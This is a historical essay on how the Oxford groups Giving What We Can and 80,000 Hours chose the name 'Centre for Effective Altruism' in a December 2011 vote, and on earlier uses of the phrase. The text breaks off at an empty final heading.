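# How "effective altruism" got its name: the 2011 vote on the Centre for Effective Altruism

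## Why two Oxford groups needed a name in 2011

Effective altruism is the practice of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the findings. The movement of people who try to do this has the same name, which it took from a charity. In December 2011, seventeen people connected to two small Oxford groups, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, voted on a name for the organisation that would include both groups and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism".

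Most of what we know about the vote comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found both groups and wrote down his recollections in 2014 with access to the old emails. (In 2011 he still went by Will Crouch, so he appears under that name in documents from the time.) He favoured one of the candidate names, so he was not a neutral witness, but readers can check parts of his account against other people's recollections of those months and surviving dated posts from 2011.

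### From giving to careers

Toby Ord, an ethics researcher at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with MacAskill and Bernadette Young, Ord's wife and then a trainee physician. Members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, which at the time meant charities working on poverty in the developing world. The usual figure for the launch is 23 members, although the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *When Did EA Start?* (2023), counts 30 people joining in November 2009. By 2012 the society had 264 members in 17 countries.

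Ord won people over with a talk, "Taking Charity Seriously", whose argument explains much of what came later. Benjamin Todd, who heard it as an Oxford student, described it in an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022. Ord explained the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which is roughly one year of healthy life. Britain's National Health Service will pay about £20,000 to save one. Ord then showed interventions that did the same for a tenth of the price, then for a hundredth, and said that the very best might do it for a thousandth, or around £20. Todd signed the pledge about a week later. He was the first person to join after the official launch who wasn't a founding member.

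That argument, that options which look alike can differ enormously in how much good they do, seems to apply to anything a person might do with their life, not just to donations. Todd applied it to jobs. If some charities do a thousand times more good than others, some careers presumably do too. At the very least, someone who works for a charity could move to a much better one.

Two other ideas were circulating. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Replaceability is the point that if you turn down a job, someone else will usually take it, so your contribution is only the difference between what you would do in the post and what they would have done. Together, these ideas lead to the surprising conclusion that a banker who donates half the salary could make more difference than a charity worker. The charity worker's replacement would probably have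 done much the same work, but the banker's replacement would probably not have donated as much. Todd thinks Brian Tomasik, a utilitarian blogger, had written up both ideas by 2010.

At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, Todd mentioned that he was thinking of giving a talk on which career does the most good, and MacAskill said he had been planning the same talk. They wrote it together and gave it in February 2011 to perhaps 20 or 25 people. MacAskill argued for earning to give in the first half. In the second half, "which no one remembered", Todd argued that research, government policy and advocacy could do even more good. Todd estimates that about six listeners changed their careers completely. One of them, Richard Batty, told MacAskill that he ought to start an organisation, and over the summer Batty, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade set up High Impact Careers. Todd drifted away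 for some months, then came back in August or September and took charge of the organisation.

This is why sources give different founding dates for 80,000 Hours. MacAskill counts from the February talk, which he calls a soft launch. The EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, an encyclopedia entry on the movement's main discussion site, gives July 2011. Others count from the public launch that autumn. These are different events in the group's history, and it matters little which one a writer picks.

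### How High Impact Careers became 80,000 Hours

Todd hated the name High Impact Careers. In the autumn of 2011 the team held a brainstorming session, and Todd remembers every suggestion being bad until a volunteer, whom he remembers as Tom, proposed "70,000 Hours". It came from the first line of a philosophy paper by MacAskill, which told readers that they had about 70,000 hours in their careers. According to 80,000 Hours, the paper was *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*. The team voted on the suggestions, and "70,000 Hours" won. Todd then asked around about the number, and a friend who was a professor of poetry told him that "80,000 Hours" had a much better rhythm. Working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years also comes to exactly 80,000 hours, and MacAskill edited his paper to match.

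Todd, speaking more than ten years later, dates this to "October or something", and posts from the time suggest that he is about right. Ruairi (2011) started a discussion titled *making a utilitarian charity* on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, and it ran through that autumn. On 24 October one user reported there that Giving What We Can and High Impact Careers were "starting to take off". On 4 November another still wrote of "high impact careers (HIC)", but by 28 November Ruairi was asking how best to promote "80,000 hours". On the rationality forum LessWrong, a member of the web team explained under a notice of the *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy* that this was High Impact Careers rebranded: "Same team, same message". So the public change came in November, a few weeks after the private decision. According to the EA Forum entry, the old name lasted "a year or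 so", which cannot be correct if the group began in July 2011.

The launch was rushed. The team pitched MacAskill's paper to the press as a story about Oxford academics who thought bankers could do more good than charity workers, provided they gave their earnings away. BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme invited MacAskill on at short notice, and the team stayed up all night to build a website. Some listeners who searched for 80,000 Hours afterwards could not find it.

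### A word for a kind of person

By the autumn, the Oxford groups were advising people on their careers as well as their donations, but most of the phrases in use, such as those Kaufman would list in 2012, were about charity. "Smart giving", for example, did not describe a civil servant who picked a department for the good she could do there, or a student who chose a doctorate for the same reason.

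On 13 October 2011 MacAskill emailed the High Impact Careers team to say that they lacked a word for a person who "pursues a high impact lifestyle". He called this an obstacle for the whole "utilitarianesque community" and said of the current term, "do-gooder", that "it sucks". The full version was "super-hardcore do-gooder", a self-mocking joke that worked well enough among friends but was poorly suited to a leaflet.

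The directors of both groups had also come to think that the best thing any of them could do was to persuade more people to live this way, and it is awkward to recruit people to something that has no name. MacAskill remembers that they were only then beginning to take marketing seriously, which made them willing to spend time on a question they might earlier have dismissed.

Kaufman confirms the main point in *Giving vs Doing* (2015), where he writes that the Oxford group wanted a name that was explicitly not limited to doing good through donations. But he was outside the group and wrote a year after MacAskill had published his own version, so he may be repeating MacAskill's account. Todd is a better witness because he was there. He recalls that the group experimented for a while with "positive ethics", a name that doesn't mention charity and was modelled on positive psychology. Positive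 psychology studied how to flourish, whereas most psychology studied how to avoid mental illness. Positive ethics would similarly tell people what it would be good to do, whereas most ethics told them what they must not do.

One obvious candidate was "utilitarian", after the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Many of the people involved accepted something like it. In Ruairi's thread, a user who lived in Oxford remarked that almost all the core members of the two groups seemed to be utilitarians or on their way to becoming so. Ruairi wanted an organisation that would say this openly. The user utilitymonster, who identified as a leader of Giving What We Can, disagreed on 25 October, twelve days after MacAskill's email. This user thought an explicitly utilitarian brand was "both too abstract and too specific to catch on" and would needlessly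 exclude people, since plenty of other moral views recommend much the same conduct. Someone can think it wrong to violate anybody's rights, or permissible to look after their own family first, and still want to do as much good as possible with whatever is left over. Ryan Carey, one of the forum's founders, added that an openly utilitarian charity would get less than 5% of the members that the Oxford groups could attract.

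The same exchange shows that charity words had also become too narrow to cover the groups' causes. Ruairi complained that both groups talked only about the third world. Utilitymonster answered that Giving What We Can was explicitly about poverty but High Impact Careers was not. Even in Giving What We Can, the most committed members were very interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), as were perhaps 10–15% of the ordinary members, according to Utilitymonster, who thought it was "exactly the right thing" for High Impact Careers to speak of lives saved in public and let committed members hear about existential risk.

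*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues from several thousand online documents that the movement presented itself differently to its public and its core from the start, emphasizing global poverty to newcomers and the long-term future to insiders, and that vague phrases such as "doing good" allowed both projects to share a label. Utilitymonster's posts fit that reading well, but they are the opinion of one pseudonymous leader. There is also a simpler reason for wanting a broad label, which is that the group had not decided which causes or careers were best and did not want a name that implied an answer. The same people could have had both motives.

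### The neighbouring circles

MacAskill's phrase "utilitarianesque community" covered more than Oxford. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes four overlapping circles that came together between 2008 and 2012, with the two Oxford groups as the youngest.

GiveWell's subject was the closest to Giving What We Can's. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to work out which charities achieve the most per dollar, and Giving What We Can drew on its research for its own recommendations.

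Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 out of a very different concern, machines that might surpass human intelligence. LessWrong, a forum on how to reason better, grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and its users also took an interest in how to give well. In December 2010 one of them, Roko Mijic, ran a contest there for the best explanation of these shared ideas, and Scott Alexander won it with an essay on "efficient charity".

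Felicifia was the smallest circle and the one with the closest ties to Oxford. Seth Baum started it in 2006, first as a personal blog and then as a group site, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper relaunched it as a forum in 2008. Anthis lists MacAskill, Ord and Holly Morgan, an Oxford student active in Giving What We Can, among its users. In the first weeks of 2010 Anthis, then a high-school student with the username WeAreNow, asked in *Utilitarian careers?* which path in life best suited a utilitarian, and the thread ran to 139 posts. The replies sorted the options into professional philanthropy, direct service and building a movement, which is close to what Todd and MacAskill told their Oxford audience a year later. High Impact Careers also looked for help on Felicifia, whose archive includes a thread headed "High Impact Careers bloggers wanted".

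These circles had so much contact that a phrase used in one could easily turn up in another. "Effective altruism" and "effective altruist" had each appeared in or near the Singularity Institute's circle some years before the Oxford vote.

### A legal home for two groups

The groups also needed a name for an organisation that did not yet exist. Giving What We Can and High Impact Careers ran on volunteers, many of them students. MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, recalls that the groups decided around August 2011 to take on paid staff, which he had been pushing for. They planned to hire Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan first.

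Paid staff need a legal employer. Under English law, an unincorporated society has no legal existence apart from its members, so it cannot sign an employment contract in its own name, and whoever hires on its behalf takes on the obligations personally. An incorporated charity can employ people, hold money and sign a lease, and it is responsible for its own liabilities. The groups could have set up one charity each, but they planned an umbrella charity instead. This is a single registered body that acts as the employer and answers to the regulator, while the projects under it each have their own public name and work.

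But an umbrella charity has to register under a name, and neither group's name would describe both a society of donors, Giving What We Can, and a careers service, High Impact Careers. The working title was "High Impact Alliance", which took its first two words from High Impact Careers when Todd was trying to drop them.

MacAskill is the source for the August date and the two names. Later events are easier to confirm. Morgan claims in an EA Forum profile to have been on the charity's founding team in 2011. Todd says in the 80,000 Hours recording that the name came out of setting up the charity, and that the charity hired five people, including him, to start in about July 2012. On 19 July 2012, in *What are your biggest questions about doing good?*, Todd asked Felicifia's users for research topics because 80,000 Hours now had "several full time staff" to work on them.

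In November 2011, the careers group had just renamed itself by a vote, and the directors decided to choose the remaining names the same way. They would collect everyone's suggestions and hold one ballot to name both the charity and the kind of person it was for.

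## The rival names and the vote of December 2011

People in both groups had been suggesting names for weeks by the time the directors agreed to hold a ballot. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) went back through the emails from that autumn and wrote that the decision took "a painfully long amount of time". He had complained about "do-gooder" on 13 October, and he dates the vote to 5 December, 53 days later.

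### From brainstorming to a ballot

People brainstormed mostly by putting a word such as "effective", "efficient" or "rational" in front of one such as "altruism", "benevolence" or "charity". They also played with acronyms. A commenter under MacAskill's post, who seems to have taken part, remembered two favourites, the Federation for Effective Altruism Research (FEAR) and the Society for the Progress of Empathetic Consequentialism Through Reasoned Evaluation (SPECTRE).

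Someone who signed his email "Tom" then turned the suggestions into something people could vote on. Tom Ash and Tom Rowlands both voted, and MacAskill doesn't say which of them wrote the email. Tom was in Val Thorens, a French ski resort, and apologised to "Michelle", presumably Michelle Hutchinson, in case he had missed a deadline.

He had noticed that most of the suggestions combined an ethical position with the idea of optimising it. To these he added a word for the group, and he listed the options for each:

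- Ethical word: altruist, do-gooder, utilitarian, humanist, empathetic, philanthropist, consequentialist, positive, benetarian.
- Maximising word: hardcore, dedicated, rational, professional, optimal, high impact, evidence-based, effective, biggest.
- Group word: alliance, group, centre, community, institute, network, association.

A full name takes one word from each list, so there are 9 × 9 × 7 = 567 combinations. Tom also let people drop any component they thought unnecessary, and leaving out the group word gives another 81.

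The list includes both "hardcore" and "do-gooder", so a name based on the old joke, such as "Hardcore Do-gooder Alliance", could have been nominated. It also includes "positive", which fits Todd's memory that the group experimented with "positive ethics". "Efficient" and "benevolence", which MacAskill remembers from the brainstorming, were no longer on the list.

Tom saw a weakness in his method, since someone might like three words separately but dislike them together. So he asked people to look through the lists and send him up to three complete names by nine o'clock on Sunday evening. He would then circulate a shortlist for the vote. To avoid steering anyone, he gave the example "Good Maximisation Group", made of words that he said nobody had suggested, although "group" was one of his seven options.

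The process therefore had two stages, nominations and then a ballot. This is hard to see in online copies of MacAskill's post, where the sentence introducing the shortlist has ended up in the middle of Tom's email, directly above his lists of words. A reader could easily mistake those lists for the shortlist, but Tom's promise of a further email makes the order clear.

### The fifteen names

MacAskill reports fifteen names on the shortlist. Here they are, grouped by maximising word:

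| Maximising word | Names on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Rational | Rational Altruist Community; Alliance for Rational Compassion; Rational Altruist Network; Centre for Rational Altruism |
| Optimal | Optimal Altruism Network; Association of Optimal Altruists; Optimal Altruists Forum |
| Evidence-based | Evidence-based Charity Association; Evidence-based Philanthropy Association; Association for Evidence-Based Altruism |
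| Effective | Effective Utilitarian Community; Centre for Effective Altruism |
| High impact | High Impact Alliance; High Impact Altruist Network |
| Big | Big Visions Network |

"Rational" appears in four names, "optimal" and "evidence-based" in three each, and "effective" and "high impact" in two each. Among the ethical words, "altruist" or "altruism" appears in nine of the fifteen names, and "utilitarian", "charity", "compassion" and "philanthropy" in one each. If the shortlist reflects the nominations, the group had nearly settled on its noun but not its adjective. However, we don't know how Tom cut the list down, and seventeen people with three nominations each could have sent him 51 names. Some names also used words that were not among his options, namely "charity", "compassion", "visions" and "forum".

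The directors also wanted a word for a kind of person, but MacAskill describes the ballot as a vote on the charity's name, so that word would have to come from whichever name won. Most names on the shortlist could provide one. The Centre for Rational Altruism would have given "rational altruist", for example, and the Evidence-based Philanthropy Association "evidence-based philanthropist". But there is no obvious word for someone who belongs to the Big Visions Network or the High Impact Alliance, so the working title would have left MacAskill's original problem unsolved.

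### What the words would have meant

MacAskill recorded which words some people preferred but almost nothing about their reasons. We can analyse how the words differ, but we can't tell how many of these differences the voters had in mind.

When the outcome is uncertain, a choice can be "rational" without being "effective". Suppose a donor can either pay for a treatment that will certainly save two lives or fund a research project that has one chance in ten of saving fifty. The project saves five lives on average, so a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has good reason to choose it. But nine times out of ten it will save nobody, and the donor will have been rational but not effective, at least in the everyday sense. People who call themselves "effective altruists" rather than "rational altruists" commit themselves to getting results instead of to a standard of reasoning.

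"Rational" would also have linked the charity to the rationality forum LessWrong. Another commenter under MacAskill's post called the word accurate but "a little dry", and thought it would deter religious people. The same commenter found that "effective" silenced objections: "How can you argue with effectiveness?" That is useful in conversation, but it is also a weakness, because hardly anyone sets out to do good ineffectively. The word also doesn't separate an intervention that works from one that works a thousand times better, and Ord's talk was about differences of that size between interventions that all worked.

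"Optimal" means the best possible, so it fits Ord's argument more closely than any of the other words. But nobody could honestly claim to be optimal, because nobody knew which charity or career was best. The claim sounds worse when it describes people. The name "Association of Optimal Altruists" seems to imply that nobody could do better than its members. A Centre for Effective Altruism can study or promote effective altruism without implying that its staff have achieved it.

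"Evidence-based" was already familiar from medicine, and it would have suited Giving What We Can, because researchers can test many treatments for the diseases of poverty in randomised trials. It would have suited the group's other interests less well. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) complains that critics sometimes take effective altruists to rely on randomised trials alone, and points out that no trial can establish the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. Putting "evidence-based" in the charity's name would have encouraged that misreading. It would also have poorly suited the committed members of Giving What We Can who cared most about existential risk.

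"Strategic" emphasises planning, especially the choice of what to work on. GiveWell later wrote of "strategic cause selection", which meant staying open to any cause because some offer much more scope for doing good than others. This comes close to what High Impact Careers was telling students. In ordinary English, though, strategic behaviour is calculating, and a "strategic altruist" could be someone who is generous to get something in return. The problem with "high impact" is that it describes the size of an effect but not whether the effect is good.

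Of the nouns, "utilitarian" would have committed the group most firmly, because it names a moral theory. Utilitymonster had argued against such a brand on Felicifia in late October, but "Effective Utilitarian Community" still reached the shortlist about six weeks later. "Philanthropist" is neutral between moral theories, but it suggests a rich person giving money away and doesn't describe someone who changes careers to do more good. Still, it was close to how most people in these circles talked. *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman 2012) listed eight names in circulation three months after the vote, of which seven were about giving, aid, charity or philanthropy and the other was "Effective Altruism".

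"Altruist" requires only that a person care about the interests of others, and leaves the moral theory, the cause and the method open. But many people associate altruism with self-sacrifice, and the philosopher Peter Singer (2015) had to explain in *The Most Good You Can Do* that effective altruists need not act against their own interests and that many of them deny they are sacrificing anything. The word can also sound smug. *Some quick notes on effective altruism*, a later post on the EA Forum, reports that parents and friends disliked the name because calling yourself an altruist amounts to claiming moral superiority. The post presents this as anecdote and intuition, but the objection is easy to understand and would have applied to nine of the fifteen names.

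### Who voted, and what they wanted

MacAskill names seventeen voters. They include five people who had helped build High Impact Careers: MacAskill himself, Todd, Richard Batty, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade. Ord is on the list, but Bernadette Young, who launched Giving What We Can with him and MacAskill, is not. The other eleven are Tom Ash, Nick Beckstead, Niel Bowerman, Rob Gledhill, Michelle Hutchinson, Mark Lee, Andreas Mogensen, Holly Morgan, Sally Murray, Tom Rowlands and Matt Wage. Ash, MacAskill, Morgan and Ord had been active on Felicifia, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

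Not all the voters were from Oxford. Wage had been Singer's student at Princeton and, by Singer's account, took a job on Wall Street instead of a postgraduate place at Oxford so that he could donate more. Mark Lee was connected with Leverage Research, an American organisation founded that year. In its own history, Leverage Research (2023) calls its early period "an experiment in research and coordination".

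MacAskill remembers that he was pushing for "effective altruism", while Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism" and "the Leverage folks" preferred "strategic altruism". He adds that nobody felt very strongly and that everyone was happy to accept the result. Since his own favourite won, people who preferred the other names would be better sources on whether everyone was happy to accept it.

The preference for "strategic" has some outside support. In 2012 Lee and Jacy Anthis started a network of student groups, which Anthis recalls they called the Strategic Altruism Network before settling on The High Impact Network. On LessWrong in 2014, the user thebestwecan remembered "strategic altruism" as the more common phrase on Felicifia, though less catchy, but added "I could be wrong though". That user was apparently also Anthis, so both recollections probably come from the same person.

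But "strategic" is not on the shortlist, or even among Tom's nine maximising words, although he told the group he had been through all the suggestions. Perhaps the Leverage people raised it in conversation and never sent it in. The plural "folks" is also odd, because Lee is the only voter on the list with a known link to Leverage. His colleagues may have joined the discussion without voting, or MacAskill's list may be missing some names.

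### Checking MacAskill's account

In 2014, MacAskill wrote that he thought the list was complete but was not certain. In the 2019 chapter he described "a democratic process among seventeen people" and gave the same names in the same order, without the warning. Nothing in the chapter suggests that he had rechecked the list. Seventeen is the best available figure, but it rests only on MacAskill's count from old emails.

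MacAskill also gives two dates for the vote. The 2014 post puts it on 5 December 2011, and the 2019 chapter puts it on 3 December without explaining the change. The 2014 date is probably right. MacAskill had the emails in front of him when he wrote the post, and 5 December was a Monday, which fits Tom's Sunday evening deadline for names. If Tom meant Sunday 4 December, people were still sending in names on the 3rd and could not yet have voted on a shortlist. But MacAskill reproduces Tom's email without a date, so Tom may have meant an earlier Sunday, in which case either date is possible.

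Later retellings don't help settle such points, because they seem to depend on MacAskill. Singer mentions two of the losing names, High Impact Alliance and Evidence-based Charity Association, and calls the Centre for Effective Altruism "the clear winner". Both names are on MacAskill's shortlist, and the verdict matches his. The *Timeline of effective altruism* repeats the 5 December date. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history from 2023, quotes MacAskill's post but describes "two months of internal polling and debate", which sounds more elaborate than the one call for names and one vote that MacAskill mentions.

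The other voters have left very little. One participant mentioned the vote in an online discussion in 2014 but gave no count.

MacAskill writes that the Centre for Effective Altruism won "by quite a clear margin", but he gives no figures and doesn't explain how the voting worked. With seventeen voters and fifteen names, the method could have mattered a great deal. If each person had one vote, a name could have won with three votes while the other fourteen got one each.

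A more realistic danger is that similar names split the vote. Suppose seven people wanted a "rational" name and divided their votes 3, 2, 1 and 1 among the four on offer, while five wanted "effective altruism" and all chose the only name that contained it. The Centre for Effective Altruism would have won by five votes to three, even though more people preferred "rational". This would have been much less of a problem if voters could rank the names or choose several, as they could when sending in nominations.

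The day after the 2014 post appeared, someone replying in the comments to a remark addressed to "Will" wrote that another of his own suggestions had been the Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism, or IDEA, "which came second to CEA". The commenter is almost certainly MacAskill, yet IDEA is not among the fifteen names in his post. He may have copied out an incomplete shortlist, a voter may have written the name in, or he may have been thinking of an earlier, more informal round.

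If IDEA came second, the two leading names both contained "effective altruism", and the phrase won comfortably even though its supporters were split between them. If IDEA was never on the ballot, the Centre for Effective Altruism was the only option with that phrase, while "rational" was spread across four, so a clear margin is much weaker evidence of which word the group preferred.

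## Earlier uses of the phrase, and what it means to have coined it

Whatever the margin, the voters did not choose a phrase that nobody had used before. At least two people had already put the words together, one in 2003 and one in 2007, and a third has said that people used the phrase on Felicifia and in conversation for years before the vote. Even so, many accounts say that the Oxford group coined "effective altruism" in 2011. Whether they are right depends on what "coined" means, and it can mean any of these:

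- putting the two words together;
- using them for the same idea as people do today;
- adopting them as a name;
- making the name stick, so that other people use it too.

A person can do some of these without the others. For example, a writer can put two words together without meaning to name anything, and years later a group can adopt the same words as a name without knowing about the earlier use.

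### The SL4 page of 2003

Someone who signed as Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. In January 2023, Kaufman pasted the text under MacAskill's post in case the archived copy disappeared.

Anand had no doubt that giving $1,000 to a foundation that fights AIDS was more altruistic than spending it on jewellery for a loved one. But if the donor learned of another use for the money that would help humanity much more, and for longer, Anand thought they should choose that, even though it felt less satisfying. The best examples Anand knew of had the wiki label "SingularityExplicitAndImplicitWork", which presumably meant working directly or indirectly towards the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Anand called these the "most effectively altruistic" forms of work.

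This is very close to the modern idea. Anand holds the resources fixed, compares a good use of them with a better one, and warns that the more moving cause may not be the more useful one. The argument covers work as well as money, as the Oxford group would later want. But it lacks much of effective altruism's method, because Anand doesn't try to measure how much good each cause does. Ord compared interventions by the cost of a year of healthy life, whereas Anand gives no figures for either AIDS or the Singularity.

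The page arguably also used the phrase as a name. But writers on early wikis usually made page titles by running capitalised words together, so titles looked like technical terms even if nobody used them that way. Another user, Observer, added a note that "IntuitiveSelfishness" is not the same as "RationalSelfishness" or "EffectiveSelfishness", which suggests that contributors could attach "effective" to almost anything. There is no sign that anyone called themselves an effective altruist because of the page.

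The usual date of January 2003 is uncertain. It comes from an August 2017 comment, which credits a Reddit user with finding the page. The text that Kaufman copied has only the date of its last edit, 4 October 2003, and Anand may have revised the argument between January and then. Either date is more than three years before Yudkowsky's essay, so the order of events doesn't change.

*Effective altruism*, a hostile entry on RationalWiki, calls Anand's phrase "effectively altruistic" the earliest known use of the term, although the title of Anand's page is closer. The entry also says that Anand recommended donating to the Singularity Institute, which the surviving text of the page doesn't mention. Neither RationalWiki nor the commenters under MacAskill's post cite anything in print from before 2003, but they seem to have looked mainly at wikis, blogs and forums close to the movement. Both words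 are ordinary English, and someone may well have put them together in a book or a sermon decades earlier. Finding such a use would probably not change our view of who made the phrase a name.

### Yudkowsky's sentence of 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity*, published in May 2007, starts with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The first group was asked about 2,000 birds and offered $80, the second was asked about 20,000 and offered $78, and the third was asked about 200,000 and offered $88. At the first group's rate of four cents a bird, the third group should have offered $8,000.

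Yudkowsky gives two possible explanations. People may picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how that image makes them feel, which doesn't change with the number of birds. Or they may be paying to feel they have done their duty, in which case the amount depends on the person rather than the number of birds. People respond similarly when human lives are at risk. When researchers raised the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, people offered only about four times as much money.

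Yudkowsky concludes that "if you want to be an effective altruist", you need to use the part of the brain that handles the zeroes, not just the part that pities the bird.

Yudkowsky didn't need to define "effective altruist", since his sentence would mean much the same if he had written "if you want your altruism to be effective". The phrase didn't imply a movement, any more than "an effective teacher" does. Still, he used it for a kind of person, and in October 2011 MacAskill would complain of having no good word for that kind of person.

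The essay's idea is only part of what effective altruism later came to mean. Anyone who wants to do the most good has to take into account the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000, but the essay doesn't discuss whether the money should go to birds at all. Anand came closer to effective altruism by comparing causes.

### Did Oxford reinvent it?

Kaufman found Yudkowsky's sentence in July 2014 and added it to *A Name for a Movement?*. That December, a commenter under MacAskill's post used the sentence to argue that MacAskill had been unfair to Yudkowsky's institute. The commenter wrote that the term had not originated in Oxford, and that it was "a stretch" even to say that people at the Centre for Effective Altruism had reinvented it independently, because many of them, including Ord, had read LessWrong.

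They had the opportunity to see it. In June 2011 LessWrong users put the essay up for discussion in a rerun of Yudkowsky's older posts. On 22 November, thirteen days before the vote, the LessWrong notice about the 80,000 Hours website linked to *Scope Insensitivity*. So somebody writing about the Oxford group had the essay in mind while the group was looking for a name. But that person used "optimal philanthropy" in the notice's title, which shows that someone could link to the essay without picking up the phrase.

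The commenter may also have been wrong to focus on Ord. MacAskill remembers being the one who pushed for "effective altruism", so what he had read matters more. Gleiberman cites posts by MacAskill on Felicifia and LessWrong, the earliest from 2010. MacAskill clearly knew both sites, but he may not have read the 2007 essay or remembered how it ended.

Yudkowsky replied in May 2015 and turned down most of the credit. He wrote that there are "only so many things you can call it", so it isn't surprising when people reinvent a phrase by accident. He had been surprised to find this one in his own essay, and he thought it would be stranger if Ord remembered it than if he didn't. Yudkowsky was proud to have used the term once, but he wrote that saying he had coined it "might be giving me too much credit", especially since the Oxford group had reached it by a more careful process.

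This carries some weight because he had something to gain by agreeing with the commenter. His point about the small number of possible names is also good. Tom's lists included both "effective" and "altruist", so "effective altruist" was one of only 81 pairs of a maximising word and an ethical word.

But nobody can show that the reinvention was independent. People sometimes forget that they heard or read a phrase and later think they came up with it. If that happened here, neither MacAskill's memory nor his emails would show it. Kaufman writes in *How old is the effective altruism movement?* (2023) that Yudkowsky "coincidentally" used the term years before the movement settled on it. Yudkowsky's description, "not-quite-coincidental", seems better, because he and the Oxford group were writing about similar things for overlapping readers and had the same few words to choose from.

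### The claim about Felicifia

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion of a survey that asked effective altruists when they had first heard the term, one user objected that nobody had invented it until late 2011. Thebestwecan, who was apparently Anthis, replied that "effective altruism" had been in use several years before the Centre adopted it, in casual conversation and, though less definitively than later, on Felicifia.

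If this is right, it matters more than Anand's page or Yudkowsky's sentence, because several of the voters had been on Felicifia and would have been choosing a phrase that people in their own community were already using.

Others in the discussion asked for an example, but nobody gave one with a date. In his 2022 history, Anthis recalls once having the idea of creating an academic field called "effective altruistic studies". He mentions it among his early threads on Felicifia but gives no date. Even if he wrote it before the vote, it would show only that one user had combined the words, not that the forum used them as a label. Anthis also writes that the term was in use by 2003, but he can't mean on Felicifia, which didn't exist yet.

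Dated posts suggest that Felicifia's users discussed the idea in other words. People answering WeAreNow's question about careers in 2010 wrote of "do-gooders" and "the most effective causes". That November, cjb (2010) mentioned "donating significantly to effective charities" in *Hi everyone!*. In May 2011, LunarLeo (2011) wanted to teach people about "the ineffectiveness of normal emotional giving" in *I'm simply not cut out for it*, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about the birds. In October, Ruairi proposed a "utilitarian charity". "Effective altruism" would have suited any of these posts, yet MacAskill, who used the forum, was still looking for a word that month.

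### What searches and memories can show

People in the 2014 discussion also searched for earlier uses of the phrase. A Google search for "effective altruism" in pages from 2008 to 2011 seemed, at a glance, to turn up nothing. Someone who searched Felicifia found no mention before 2012. To check that the method could find older posts, they searched for "suffering" and found a post from 2007. Felicifia's own search tool couldn't search for the phrase because it ignored both "effective" and "altruism" as too common.

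These searches could easily have missed earlier uses, and they couldn't have found any from casual conversation. A search for the exact phrase "effective altruism" would miss "effective altruist" and "effective altruistic studies", and the Google search started too late to include Anand or Yudkowsky. Parts of Felicifia had also disappeared. In *felicifia a utilitarianism forum*, a LessWrong user complains that a Felicifia post had vanished and that Google couldn't find it. According to the *Timeline of Felicifia*, Ryan Carey moved a wiki to the old forum's address in July 2011, three years before these searches.

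So a failed search is poor evidence that nobody on Felicifia ever wrote the phrase, but much better evidence that it wasn't common. If users had been saying "effective altruism" for years, some of the surviving posts should contain it.

The voters' memories are similarly limited as evidence. One voter wrote in the same discussion that they couldn't remember anyone treating the phrase as already in use, and that they would expect someone to remember if it had been. This is reasonable evidence that the phrase wasn't in regular use, because at least four of the voters had been active on Felicifia and one of them would probably have recognised it. But they could easily have missed or forgotten a single earlier use, since even Yudkowsky was surprised to find his own.

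People can also remember a name as older than it is. On the day MacAskill published his history, one commenter wrote that they had been involved since before the term became popular but couldn't remember the movement "ever not being called" effective altruism. Anthis may have made the same mistake about Felicifia, though he did add that he could be wrong.

### "Coined" in later accounts

The table sets each case against the four meanings of "coined".

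| Case | Put the words together | Meant the same idea | Adopted them as a name | Made the name stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's page, 2003 | Yes, the earliest known | Mostly, but without measurement | Only as a page title | No |
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2007 | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Felicifia before the vote | Possibly | Probably, if anyone used them | No dated example | No |
| Oxford, 2011 | Yes, but not first | Yes | Yes | Not by the vote alone |

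MacAskill uses "coined" in his 2019 chapter, and Bauer (2023), in *What's effective altruism?*, writes that a group including MacAskill and Ord "coined the term in 2011". Most writers who use "coined" don't say whether they mean that the group was the first to combine the two words or that it introduced them as a name. The words had been combined at least eight years earlier, so the claim is wrong in the first sense. But to coin a phrase usually means to introduce it as a name, and in that sense the claim is fair. The only known rival is the title of Anand's page, which nobody else seems to have adopted.

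RationalWiki's entry makes the opposite mistake. It says that the effective altruism subculture "originated around LessWrong" and then mentions Anand and Yudkowsky, as if their use of the words supported the claim. LessWrong influenced the movement, but the earlier uses don't show that the Oxford group got its name there.

Other accounts are worded more carefully. Gleiberman writes that after the launch of the Centre the movement "became officially known as" effective altruism. This leaves open who first thought of the phrase, though it is unclear who could make a movement's name official. According to a page at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, the movement "developed during the 2000s", while its name was coined in 2011.

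One encyclopedia entry on the Centre calls the 2011 choice the first use of the term "in its current sense". That qualification rules out the earlier use by Yudkowsky, who was only describing someone, but not the one by Anand, whose idea most effective altruists would recognise as their own. It would rule out both if the "current sense" were the name of a movement, but the phrase didn't have that sense in December 2011 either, because the voters were naming a charity and a kind of person.

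## How the name of a legal entity became the name of a movement

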